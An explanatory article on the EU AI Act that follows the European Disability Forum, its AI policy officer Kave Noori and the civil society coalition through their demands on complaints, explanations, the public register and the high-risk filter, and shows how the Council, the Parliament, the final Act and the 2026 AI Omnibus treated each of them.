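# Kave Noori, the European Disability Forum and the civil society coalition on the EU AI Act

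## Who were Kave Noori, the European Disability Forum and the coalition?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and governments, members of the European Parliament, companies and campaigners argued over its wording for the next three years. The campaigners included a coalition of rights groups coordinated by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. The European Disability Forum (EDF), the umbrella body of organisations of persons with disabilities in Europe, helped draft the coalition's main statements. Kave Noori joined EDF as its AI policy officer in January 2023, more than a year after the coalition had made its central demands public, and took part in the last year of the negotiations.

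### How the AI Act became law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the directly elected Parliament then amend the proposal separately. Once each has settled its position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues to negotiate a single text. The Council and the Parliament must both adopt that text before it becomes law. Because the AI Act is a regulation, not a directive, it applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments first having to turn it into national law.

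Campaigners can ask for almost anything while the Council and the Parliament are still writing their positions. In the trilogues, the negotiators mostly choose between the two positions or blend them, so a demand that neither side has taken up by then has little chance of success.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council settles its position |
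| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament votes on its position |
| Summer to December 2023 | Trilogues |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament adopts the final text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts it |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators agree on the text of the AI Omnibus |
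| 29 June 2026 | Final adoption of the AI Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |

The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act before most of its duties had begun to apply. According to the law firm Cooley, companies and member states had complained that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. The Commission responded with what it called targeted simplification. In Amnesty International's *EU: AI Omnibus deal*, Amnesty and eight other groups, several of them from the coalition, asked lawmakers to reject the deal.

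Four terms recur throughout the dispute: provider, deployer, high-risk system and market surveillance authority. Suppose a software firm builds a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it. The firm is the provider, because it develops the system and puts it on the market. The chain is the deployer, because it uses the system in its work. (Drafts and campaign statements up to 2023 often call the deployer the "user", a term that does not include the job applicant.) Hiring appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, so the program is in principle a high-risk system and falls under the Act's main duties. The list also covers systems that monitor students, assess creditworthiness or determine who gets welfare benefits, all examples from Access Now's *Joint statement* of September 2023. AI can also count as high-risk when it is a safety component of a regulated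 product, such as a toy or a medical device. The market surveillance authority is the national body that checks whether systems on the market comply with the Act.

The applicant whom the program rejects has none of these roles. The Commission had modelled its proposal on product safety law, which mainly covers what a manufacturer must do before selling a product. In 2021 the coalition complained that the proposal gave no individual rights to the people affected by AI systems.

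### Why EDF took up AI

EDF speaks for more than 100 million Europeans with disabilities, and it was working on AI before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In 2020 its staff answered Commission consultations and met members of the cabinet of Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible. They wanted the law to make AI systems accessible to persons with disabilities. The Commission's proposal left accessibility to voluntary codes of conduct, and only for systems that were not high-risk. In autumn 2021, EDF's staff reported this failure to their executive committee in *EDF Position on EC Artificial Intelligence proposal* (2021) and proposed trying again with the Parliament and the Council.

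In the paper, EDF acknowledged that the technology can help persons with disabilities. Speech recognition can caption conversations for people who are hard of hearing, and computer vision can help blind people make sense of their surroundings. But EDF also cited HireVue, a video-interview program that large employers had used, for bias against candidates with unusual facial expressions or voices, such as stroke survivors. It also cited an algorithm at Austria's public employment service that gave lower scores to women, persons with disabilities and people over 30. Some of this evidence is thin. EDF took its cases from other people's reports, and a few of them, such as the insurer whose website detects a screen reader and infers a disability, are hypothetical.

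EDF's legal argument was stronger. The EU and all its member states are parties to the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which obliges them to ensure equal access to information technology. Leaving accessibility to the goodwill of companies was hard to reconcile with that obligation. EDF added that the EU had no comprehensive equality law for persons with disabilities outside employment, so the AI Act could not simply rely on other legislation to address discrimination in areas such as schools or insurance.

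Noori and his colleague Marine Uldry gave a further example in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Kave Noori and Marine Uldry from the European Disability Forum*, from about autumn 2023. The Canadian professor Jutta Treviranus had helped to test models for guiding self-driving cars in a simulation. A friend of hers moves her wheelchair backwards across intersections, and in the simulation a model failed to recognise her as a pedestrian and ran her over. After training on more traffic data, the usual remedy for an inaccurate model, it ran her over with greater confidence. The anecdote is second-hand, but it explains why EDF did not expect larger datasets alone to solve the problem and wanted disabled people involved in development from the start.

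In 2021 EDF also decided to write its own amendments on matters of particular importance to persons with disabilities, such as accessibility and privacy, and to support its partners on the governance and accountability of AI. In its paper, EDF endorsed existing calls from EDRi and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, for a way to complain and seek remedies, and added that complaint procedures must themselves be accessible. It also backed a demand from EDRi and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) that deployers study the effects on human rights before using a high-risk system.

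### Noori's role

Mher Hakobyan, EDF's accessibility officer, prepared the 2021 paper with support from Alejandro Moledo, its head of policy. Hakobyan was also the contact for EDF's public appeal on the proposal, *EU law must ensure trustworthy and accessible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and both names appear under an EDF article for Global Accessibility Awareness Day, apparently from May 2022. They are the people at EDF whom the available sources connect with the AI Act before Noori. Uldry, EDF's human rights policy coordinator, spoke about AI alongside Noori in 2023, but nothing shows that she led the work on the Act earlier. In Amnesty International's March 2024 press release on the Parliament's vote, a Mher Hakobyan spoke as its adviser on AI. This is probably the same person, though Amnesty did not mention EDF.

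Noori's post came with a grant from the European AI & Society Fund, then called the European AI Fund. EDF announced in *European AI Fund enables us to work in Disability-inclusive Artificial Intelligence* that it was one of 14 new organisations the fund had chosen to support. EDF expected to start in November 2022, but its project page, *Disability Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives a five-year period starting on 1 January 2023, the month Noori arrived. He and Uldry called the money a "gamechanger" for EDF's capacity. They were talking to the funder, but the claim is plausible because an accessibility officer had previously handled EDF's AI work.

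The job is to lobby EU policymakers, teach EDF's member organisations about AI, and explain disability to developers and officials. Teaching the members may have been the hardest part. Noori and Uldry described an "uphill battle" in which many national members were too busy securing shelter and social support for disabled people to lobby on AI themselves. EDF held a conference on AI for them in Sweden in March 2023, followed by online workshops on subjects such as employment and social security. After the Act passed, Noori wrote *A disability-inclusive Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a guide for members who wanted to monitor how their governments applied it. According to *Kave Noori*, his speaker profile for the data protection conference CPDP, he has also written weekly articles for the Swedish Data Protection Forum and sat on a Canadian technical committee on standards for accessible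 and equitable AI.

How much of the coalition's work in 2023 was his is impossible to tell. The joint statements list organisations as drafters and never individuals.

### The statement of 30 November 2021

The coalition's founding document is a statement that ten organisations drafted and more than a hundred others signed. The ten were:

- EDRi and Access Now, which work on digital rights across borders;
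- Panoptykon Foundation, epicenter.works and Bits of Freedom, digital rights groups from Poland, Austria and the Netherlands;
- AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions;
- Fair Trials, which works on criminal justice;
- PICUM, a platform for the rights of undocumented migrants;
- ANEC, which represents consumers in the setting of technical standards;
- EDF.

*An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021, available in Amnesty International's copy) sets out nine goals. The first concerns the design of the whole law. The Commission had sorted AI systems in advance into levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. The drafters objected that the risk also depends on where and how somebody uses a system, which nobody can fully know beforehand. They also thought the lists were too rigid. The EU could add new uses to the high-risk list, but only under eight existing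 headings, and it had no comparable procedure for adding banned practices. The drafters asked for a way to update every list, and for new high-risk headings on healthcare and insurance. An expandable list of bans makes it harder for companies to decide what to build, which the drafters tried to address by asking for written criteria.

The second goal was a longer list of bans. It included identifying people at a distance in public places, for instance by face recognition, whether live or afterwards and regardless of who does it. It also included emotion recognition, crime prediction by police, and profiling migrants in ways that restrict the right to seek asylum. Goals three to five, on accountability, called for fundamental rights assessments by deployers, a public register of where high-risk systems are in use, and rights and redress for the people affected. Goal six was to make all AI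 systems accessible, and goal seven was to publish their energy use and emissions.

The eighth goal was to confine harmonised standards to genuinely technical matters and leave questions such as how to mitigate bias to legislators. Under EU product law, companies can show that they comply by following these standards, which private standardisation bodies write. The drafters described these bodies as opaque and dominated by industry. The ninth goal covered the remaining issues, including the staffing of the authorities. The Commission had foreseen between 1 and 25 full-time posts per member state, which the drafters thought clearly insufficient.

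The wording of the joint statement shows EDF's influence. Its demand for "horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements", which would apply irrespective of risk and extend to instruction manuals, matches EDF's own paper of that autumn almost word for word, as does its demand to protect the data of people under guardianship. But EDF did not get everything into the joint statement. Its own paper called for a ban on AI systems that determine access to education or jobs, while the coalition accepted regulating them as high-risk. EDF had been more lenient on emotion recognition, with exceptions for research and for assistive tools that disabled people use themselves. The joint statement has no such exceptions. It ends with a note that the text is a baseline and that signatories are free to hold more specific positions.

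Sources differ on the number of signatories. The drafters wrote of 114 organisations, a figure Computer Weekly repeated, but the copy Amnesty published has 120 names. EDF's *Civil society and EDF call on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) announces 115 signatories but lists 114. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) refers in its opening line to EDRi and 119 others, 120 in total, but lists more than 120. The coalition gave the number as 123 when it referred back to the statement in April 2023.

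Comparing the lists name by name explains most of the discrepancy. All 114 signatories on EDF's list are also among Amnesty's 120, and the other six include Human Rights Watch. EDRi's list has four names that appear on neither of the others, including the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights. Organisations evidently kept signing after the drafters had finalised the text, and nobody corrected the totals.

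### Who belonged to the coalition, and where BEUC stood

The members themselves used the word "coalition". In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), they described three years of work together as digital, human rights and social justice groups. Membership is easiest to judge from the lists of drafters, because signing a statement took far less commitment than writing it. Eight organisations helped draft the 2021 statement and both major statements of 2023, one to the Parliament in April and one to the trilogue negotiators in July: EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Bits of Freedom, EDF, Fair Trials, Panoptykon and PICUM.

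The other drafters changed around these eight. ANEC and epicenter.works were no longer drafting in 2023. By April of that year, six groups had joined: Amnesty International, ECNL, Electronic Frontier Norway, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, ARTICLE 19 and the Greek group Homo Digitalis. ARTICLE 19's *European Parliament: Make sure the AI act protects peoples' rights!* (2023) listed fourteen drafters that month. Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* listed thirteen in July, after ARTICLE 19 and Homo Digitalis had become signatories only and the Hermes Center from Italy had joined as a drafter.

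BEUC did not draft or sign any of the three. It lobbied in its own name, making recommendations for the trilogues in July 2023, as reported in Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*, and sending policymakers a letter, *AI Act* (2023), that October. It also worked with part of the coalition. On 7 September 2023 BEUC, Access Now, EDRi and 115 other organisations published *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), which opposed a rule that would let providers decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, Panoptykon and PICUM signed it, but EDF did not. Later that month Amnesty International published *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law* (2023), an open letter that ECNL drafted with two other civil liberties networks. Neither BEUC nor EDF signed it.

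No joint letter from 2021 to 2023 signed by both EDF and BEUC has come to light, but this does not imply a quarrel. In 2021, EDF endorsed BEUC's position on complaints and its call for independent checks of high-risk systems. The July 2023 statement, which EDF helped to write, made the same demand about self-classification that BEUC and its partners made in September. It is not known why EDF's name is missing from the September text, but it may be chance, given the many signatories and short deadline.

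Both organisations did sign together once the AI Omnibus reopened debate over the Act. In February 2026 they and others signed the European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators*, which defended a registration duty for providers. On 8 April 2026 they joined doctors, hospitals and product-testing bodies in signing HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* to keep AI in products such as medical devices and toys under the Act's high-risk rules.

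## What did the coalition want for people harmed by AI, and what became law?

The Commission's 2021 proposal gave affected people no rights, so someone harmed by a banned system, or by a high-risk system that broke the rules, could not have challenged it under the Act. In May 2022, nine coalition members, including EDF, proposed seven amendments to change this. EDRi's two-page *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* set out these proposals and developed one of the goals of the November 2021 statement.

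### Why the coalition thought existing law fell short

The EU already had the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and several anti-discrimination directives, so the drafters had to explain why these were not enough. They pointed out that the GDPR covers only personal data and that its rules on automated decisions apply only to those that are "solely" automated. If a caseworker signs off on a computer-generated score, the office can argue that a human made the decision.

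Anti-discrimination law protects a limited set of characteristics. It is also hard to use against indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A rejected applicant would have to show how the AI system treats other people, but usually only the provider and the deployer have that information.

Many people never learn that an AI system affected them. Article 52 of the proposal required a notice for some "limited risk" systems, such as chatbots, but the drafters found no similar duty to notify people affected by high-risk systems. A claimant, for example, might not know that a program had helped to cut her benefits.

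One gap particularly concerned disabled people. The drafters noted in a footnote that the GDPR does not always guarantee explicit consent, for instance to people deprived of legal capacity. The provision they cited allows others to process sensitive data, such as health data, to protect the vital interests of someone who legally cannot consent. A person under guardianship may therefore have no say over data used in a decision about her.

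### The seven amendments

The drafters asked for:

1. A new title in the Act, "rights of affected persons", to hold the other rights.
2. A right not to be subject to an AI system that breaks the Act, either because the Act bans it or because it fails the requirements. This would have let individuals invoke rules that providers and deployers otherwise owe only to the authorities.
3. A right to information. People would learn that they had been exposed to a high-risk system or one covered by Article 52, and anyone significantly affected could ask for more.
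4. A right to complain to a national supervisory authority about a violation of one's rights under the Act.
5. A right to be represented, and a right for public interest organisations to complain to the authority. The second part would cover standalone complaints, which an organisation files in its own name without a named victim.
6. A right to an effective remedy against the authority itself.
7. A right to an effective remedy against a user (deployer) who infringes a person's rights.

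The drafters wanted legislators to adopt all seven amendments together, and the rights depend on one another. Few people will complain about a system they have never heard of, and an authority that nobody can take to court can ignore complaints. Amendments four to seven also had a precedent in the GDPR, which already lets people complain to a data protection authority, sue that authority, sue the organisation that misused their data, and ask a non-profit body to act for them.

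The seven amendments addressed disabled people's needs less completely than the drafters' analysis did. None of them changed the rules on consent for people under guardianship. The paper also included no request for explanations in accessible formats, although EDF had insisted in its 2021 position that complaint procedures be accessible.

### The case against new rights

The legislators put the main counterargument in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. It is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed. A claimant can appeal against a refused benefit, and a rejected job applicant can sue for discrimination, whether or not a computer was involved.

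A related argument is that product safety law is enforced by authorities that inspect goods, not through lawsuits by individual buyers. Noori accepts that the Act is a product safety law but sees this as a weakness. In the European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, from June 2026, he wrote that the Act treats discrimination by an AI system as a product defect, much like a fault in a light bulb.

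The argument about cost has weaker support in the legal texts. In recitals to the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators wrote that the compliance burden was heavier than expected and warned against overlapping supervision. Their concerns were delayed standards and uncoordinated authorities, not complaints from the public, and they put no figure on the burden in those recitals.

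The claim that other remedies exist has become stronger since 2022. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) describes the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, in which an algorithm rated a woman as financially unreliable when she tried to get a phone contract. Dun & Bradstreet refused to explain the result, citing trade secrets among other defences. The EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR gave her a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. The ruling narrows the gap the coalition described, but it concerns automated decisions under the GDPR and does not clearly help someone whose refusal was signed by a caseworker.

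### What each institution wrote

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which ministers approved that December, added a right to complain and little else for affected people. The European Parliament's amendments of 14 June 2023, published in the Official Journal in 2024, went much further by adding a chapter called "Remedies" with five new articles.

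| Right | Commission, 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to an authority | None | Any natural or legal person (Article 63(11)) | Individuals and groups of individuals (Article 68a) | Any natural or legal person (Article 85) |
| Explanation of a decision | None | None | For high-risk systems (Article 68c) | For most high-risk systems in Annex III (Article 86) |
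| Notice that a high-risk system is in use | No general duty | No general duty | Yes (Article 29(6a)) | Yes, for decisions about people (Article 26(11)) |
| Court action against the authority | None | None | Yes, including after three months without a response (Article 68b) | None |
| Collective action for consumers | None | None | Yes (Article 68d) | Yes (Article 110) |
| Remedy against the deployer | None | None | None | None |

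"None" in the table means none under the Act itself. Other EU and national law continued to apply throughout.

The Parliament's drafters plainly worked from the GDPR. Article 68b still calls the complainant a "data subject", the GDPR's term for a person whose data is processed. Article 68a refers to a court remedy under Article 78, which is the correct number in the GDPR but not in the AI Act.

On the day of the vote, the European Disability Forum (EDF) called the individual right to complain positive "in theory" but objected that public interest organisations could not use it. In *Artificial Intelligence Act*, EDF argued that AI systems are too complex for complaints to be left to individuals and groups of individuals. It also criticised limiting explanations to high-risk systems, because a lower-risk system can still discriminate and the person affected would never find out why.

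BEUC concentrated on defending what the Parliament had adopted. In its letter of 2 October 2023, it asked negotiators to keep Articles 68a to 68d and the duty to inform people in Article 29(6a). Article 68d would add the AI Act to the laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive, which lets consumer organisations seek compensation for a group of consumers or an order to stop an unlawful practice. BEUC noted that the directive already covered the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Data Act, and saw no reason to treat AI differently. Negotiators kept four of the five rights in the letter in some form, but dropped Article 68b, the right to take an authority to court.

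### Who can complain, and what happens next

Article 85 follows the Council's text. Under both, "any natural or legal person having grounds to consider" that somebody has infringed the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority takes the complaint into account in its inspections and handles it under its own procedures. In the version at ai-act-law.eu, the one visible borrowing from the Parliament is an opening clause that preserves other administrative and judicial remedies.

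That wording resolves EDF's criticism of June 2023. An association with legal personality is a legal person, so it can file a complaint in its own name, without a victim or anyone's mandate. Article 85 also omits the Parliament's requirement that the AI system relate to the complainant. The independent right to complain that the coalition wanted therefore came from the Council's wording, which ministers had approved six months before EDF criticised the Parliament.

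The Council's model gives people fewer rights after they file a complaint. The Parliament would have required the authority to inform complainants of the progress and outcome of their complaints, and would have let them go to court if they heard nothing for three months. Article 85 includes neither rule. National administrative law may let complainants sue an authority that fails to act, but this will differ from country to country.

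The AI Omnibus made the AI Office, a department of the Commission, solely responsible for certain systems, including many whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can act on an Article 85 complaint about these systems. If a national authority asks it to look into a case, it must state within four months whether it will do so, but it has no such deadline when a member of the public complains.

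### A narrower right to explanation

Under Article 86 of the AI Act (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

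The Parliament's version also covered harm to "socio-economic well-being" and required the explanation to include the input data behind the decision, but the final text drops both. Negotiators excluded critical infrastructure, such as systems that manage energy or water supply, and limited the right to an explanation to cases where no other EU law provides it. The final wording is firmer in one respect, because it gives the person a right to obtain an explanation rather than just to request one.

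Recital 171, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. Article 86 of the Act does not contain that word, but deployers may rely on it to argue that the score was one factor among many and that they therefore owe no explanation.

Article 86 also sets no deadline. BEUC wants EU guidelines to require a deployer who refuses an explanation to say why within a short, fixed time. It proposes that people first ask for an explanation and then use what they learn in a complaint under Article 85.

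### One refusal under four texts

Suppose a blind woman applies for a benefit online. The form works badly with her screen reader, and two fields about her living costs stay empty. A program gives her application a low score, and a caseworker who knows little about disability signs the refusal. In a briefing, Noori warns of this kind of overreliance on AI recommendations in disability benefit decisions.

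Under the Commission's proposal, the program is high-risk and its provider has to meet technical requirements. Nobody has to tell the applicant that the program exists, and she cannot complain under the Act, though she can appeal under national law. If she relies on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, the office can reply that the caseworker made the decision.

Under the Council's text, she or a disability organisation could complain to the market surveillance authority. But neither has a right to an explanation, so they would first have to find out about the program some other way and then guess what went wrong.

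She does best under the Parliament's position. The office informs her that it used a high-risk system. The explanation she requests includes the input data, so she learns about the empty fields. She can complain alone or with other blind applicants, and she can go to court if the authority stays silent for three months. Only her disability organisation is worse off than under the Council's text, because it cannot file in its own name.

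Under the final Act, she gets the notice and the explanation, but an explanation of the decision's "main elements" may not reveal the empty fields. She might need a separate GDPR request to see her data. If the explanation is a scanned image that her screen reader cannot read, she can argue that it is not "clear and meaningful", but Article 86 has no express rule on accessible formats. Her organisation can complain but is not guaranteed an answer. Article 110 does not help her because the Representative Actions Directive protects consumers against traders, and a benefits office deciding a claim is not a trader.

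None of the four texts would get her the benefit. A market surveillance authority can order changes to a system or take it off the market, but the refusal stands until the office or a court overturns it. The coalition's seventh amendment, which proposed a remedy against the deployer, came closest to addressing this problem, but no institution adopted it.

### What applies in December 2026

Articles 85 and 86 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 110 since 27 July. The AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers. For the systems in Annex III, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

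A person or organisation can therefore complain today about a banned practice. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have included AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. People and organisations can also complain about breaches of the Act's transparency duties, such as those for chatbots. But a complaint that benefits software was trained on poor data, or that nobody supervised it properly, has no basis in the Act until the high-risk duties begin. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is in use is also delayed.

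It is unclear whether anybody can use Article 86 yet. Before the AI Omnibus, a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but not Article 86, which suggests that it applies. But Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rule that makes a system in Annex III high-risk does not yet apply.

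The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the new starting date, the Act, apart from its bans, applies to the system's operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts deployers of every high-risk system now in use from Article 86 as well. By moving the cut-off from August 2026 to December 2027, the AI Omnibus gave companies sixteen more months to bring systems under this exemption. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. A bank could keep using an old credit-scoring system indefinitely without owing its customers an explanation.

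Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. If the blind applicant's benefits office already uses its program, she may have to wait until then for rights the Act formally granted her in 2024. In the meantime, she depends on the GDPR, equality law and an ordinary appeal.

### Equality bodies and Article 77

A public equality body might be able to find out what a system does when individuals cannot. Article 77 originally allowed authorities that protect fundamental rights to demand documents about high-risk systems directly from providers and deployers. They only had to inform the market surveillance authority.

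Under the AI Omnibus, equality bodies can no longer request material directly from the company or deployer. They must send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material where necessary and pass it on "without undue delay". In the EDF briefing, Noori warned that these requests may be delayed or filtered, and that access now depends on the capacity and willingness of an authority whose expertise is mainly technical. He shared this concern with Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions.

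The new version is better in some respects. It covers "information" as well as documents, requires the authorities to help each other, and no longer mentions only the high-risk systems in Annex III. As Noori acknowledged, it also preserves any power that an equality body has under other laws to question a company directly. How much an equality body loses from the change will therefore depend partly on national law, since bodies without strong investigative powers of their own must rely on the market surveillance authority.

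The direct route under Article 77 was due to open on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus closed it six days earlier, so no equality body used it.

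## Why did the coalition want a public register of AI systems, and what did it get?

People who do not know which AI systems an authority or company runs will find it hard to use their rights to complain and to get an explanation. The Commission's 2021 proposal partly addressed this with a public EU database of the high-risk systems in Annex III (Article 60). Before putting such a system on the market, the provider would enter its contact details, the system's name and purpose, and the member states where it was available. Nobody had to record who used the system, so a reader might learn that a firm sold software for assessing benefit claims in Spain, but not which welfare offices had bought it.

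### What the coalition asked for

In their November 2021 statement, published by Amnesty International, the drafters called the database promising but said this gap undermined its purpose. They wanted four changes:

- Deployers would register each deployment of a high-risk system before it began. The entry would name the provider and the deployer and describe the context, the purpose and the people affected.
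- Deployers would publish the results of their fundamental rights impact assessment in the same entry.
- Providers would add design information, namely the system's general logic, the key design choices and what the system optimises for.
- The database would be free and easy to use, including for persons with disabilities, and machines would be able to navigate it. A researcher could then download all the entries and count, for example, how many cities use the same product.

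EDF and other coalition members explained in EDRi's *Introduce obligations on users of high-risk AI systems* why deployers had to be involved. A facial authentication system might meet every technical requirement and still be disproportionate surveillance in a particular shopping centre.

EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a list of the coalition's proposed amendments, names AlgorithmWatch as the lead drafter of the paper on the database. The April 2023 version, AlgorithmWatch's *Ensure consistent and meaningful public transparency*, expanded the demands. It called for public authorities to register every use of AI, whatever the risk. Some systems below the high-risk level, such as those that sort people by biometric features, would also go into the database. Deployers would state where and for how long they planned to use a system and how it met accessibility requirements. If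 privacy rules prevented them from publishing an impact assessment in full, they would give it to the supervisory authority and name that authority in the entry.

The demand on public authorities was the hardest to defend. The drafters argued that these bodies hold sensitive data and make decisions that seriously affect people. That is a good reason to register software that assesses benefit claims, but a town hall using an AI translation tool would also have had to complete a form with up to eleven items, including an estimate of environmental impact.

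### How an entry could support a complaint

Suppose several blind people tell a disability organisation that the same welfare office has refused them benefits. With the register the coalition wanted, the organisation could look up the office and find the program it uses, the program's provider and the impact assessment. If the assessment left out applicants who use screen readers, the organisation could cite the omission in a complaint to the market surveillance authority. It could also find other offices that use the same program and ask its members there about their experiences.

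Without a register, the organisation depends on applicants to pass on whatever the office has told them. A personal notice also reaches people only once the system is being used on them, whereas an organisation can check a register before anyone has been refused. A register entry would not show how the program scored a particular applicant, so she would still need an explanation from the office.

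### Three deployers under four texts

The table shows whether a welfare office, a private recruiter and a border police force would have to register their use of a high-risk system.

| Deployer | Commission, 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare office | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, publicly |
| Private recruiter | No | No | No, but it may volunteer | No |
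| Border police | No | No | Yes | Yes, but not publicly |

The Council was the first institution to include deployers. Its text required public bodies to register and select the system they planned to use, but exempted law enforcement, border, immigration and asylum authorities. It also exempted providers of systems for those fields, so a border force's software would not have appeared in the database. The Parliament's text did not exempt these authorities from registering as deployers, and it extended the requirement to "gatekeepers", the very large online platforms regulated by the Digital Markets Act.

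The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 49*, requires the welfare office to register before it starts using the system. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the list of what the office must enter: contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments. The coalition had asked for the place, the period of use and the people affected. The form has no separate fields for these, so readers will find them only if the summaries include them.

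Those summaries may not reveal much. In the analysis that Amnesty International published in April 2024, to which Noori contributed, the coalition objected that deployers must list risks but need not assess whether they are acceptable under fundamental rights law. Some private deployers, such as banks that assess creditworthiness, must also carry out an assessment, but they send the results to the market surveillance authority and do not have to publish them.

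A private recruiter does not have to register its use of an AI system unless it acts on behalf of a public body. A recital allows other deployers to register voluntarily, but a company has little reason to do so. The provider of the recruiter's software must register the product, but that helps a rejected applicant only if she knows its name.

The border police register their high-risk AI systems in a closed section of the database that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can read. Even there, the entry omits the summaries of the impact assessments and the provider's description of the system's inputs and operating logic. In its April 2024 analysis, the coalition called this exception the database's major shortcoming. Article 49 hides even the fact that a force uses a high-risk system, which is much harder to justify than hiding operational details that people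 could use to evade detection.

The coalition got more of what it wanted on access. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the open part of the database must be publicly available and user-friendly, and the whole database must meet "the applicable accessibility requirements". The information "should" also be machine-readable, which is weaker than the "shall" used for public access. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49* adds that access should be free and that people should be able to search by keyword. Providers must describe the system's operating logic, but the law left out the coalition's request for information about design choices and optimisation.

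### The filter

In the Commission's proposal, a system was high-risk if its purpose was listed in Annex III. The Council and the Parliament each added an exception, now known as the filter. The Council excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament covered only systems that posed a "significant risk". Under its version, a provider that saw no such risk had to notify a national authority, which then had three months to respond.

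In their joint statement of 7 September 2023, BEUC and its partners called on negotiators to restore the Commission's version. The groups objected that a company subject to the law could decide whether the law applied to it. They expected member states to interpret "high-risk" differently and authorities to lack the staff to check providers' claims. They also expected careful developers to bear the cost of compliance while unscrupulous competitors exempted themselves.

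The Council had already given the main argument for a filter in its December 2022 position, which said that the Act should not capture systems unlikely to seriously violate fundamental rights or pose other significant risks. A program that sorts job applications into folders is far less dangerous than one that ranks the applicants, but both could be high-risk under the Commission's text. The September statement did not address such cases. Its objection to self-assessment is stronger, because legislators could have exempted the folder program and still left the decision to an authority.

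Negotiators kept the filter in Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. They dropped the Parliament's notification procedure and its three-month response period. Instead, providers must document their assessment, show it to an authority on request and, under Article 49(2), register the exempted system in the EU database.

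Registration became the main safeguard because no authority approves the exemption in advance, and an authority cannot ask for the assessment of a system it does not know about. If an authority suspects that a provider has wrongly exempted a system, it can investigate, and under Article 80 it must take the database into account when making checks.

This duty also covers systems for law enforcement and migration authorities, but Article 49(4) requires providers to register them in the closed section, without stating which exemption they rely on. The coalition was therefore not quite right when it wrote in April 2024 that the duty would not apply to these systems.

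### The dispute over 100 euros

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting Article 49(2) as part of the AI Omnibus. Providers would still have had to document why their systems were not high-risk, but would no longer have had to register them. The Commission estimated that registration took at most two and a half hours on average and cost each company 100 euros. Industry largely welcomed the proposal, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, while civil society and some legislators warned of a loophole.

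The European Disability Forum (EDF) and 59 others objected in an open letter in February 2026. The co-signatories included academics and Norway's equality ombud as well as organisations, though EDF described them as organisations. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) announced the letter on 11 February, two days before the Parliament's deadline for amendments.

The signatories argued that authorities would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, so they could not tell if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. They also argued that companies would have an incentive to avoid the rules, and that the public would lose the information it needed to challenge an exemption. They considered a saving of 100 euros "severely disproportionate" to these consequences.

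The Commission's own estimate of 100 euros made its proposal hard to defend. The entry is meant to let others check a provider's claim that its system is harmless, and 100 euros is a low price for that, even if a system that really is harmless arguably should not need an entry in a database of high-risk systems.

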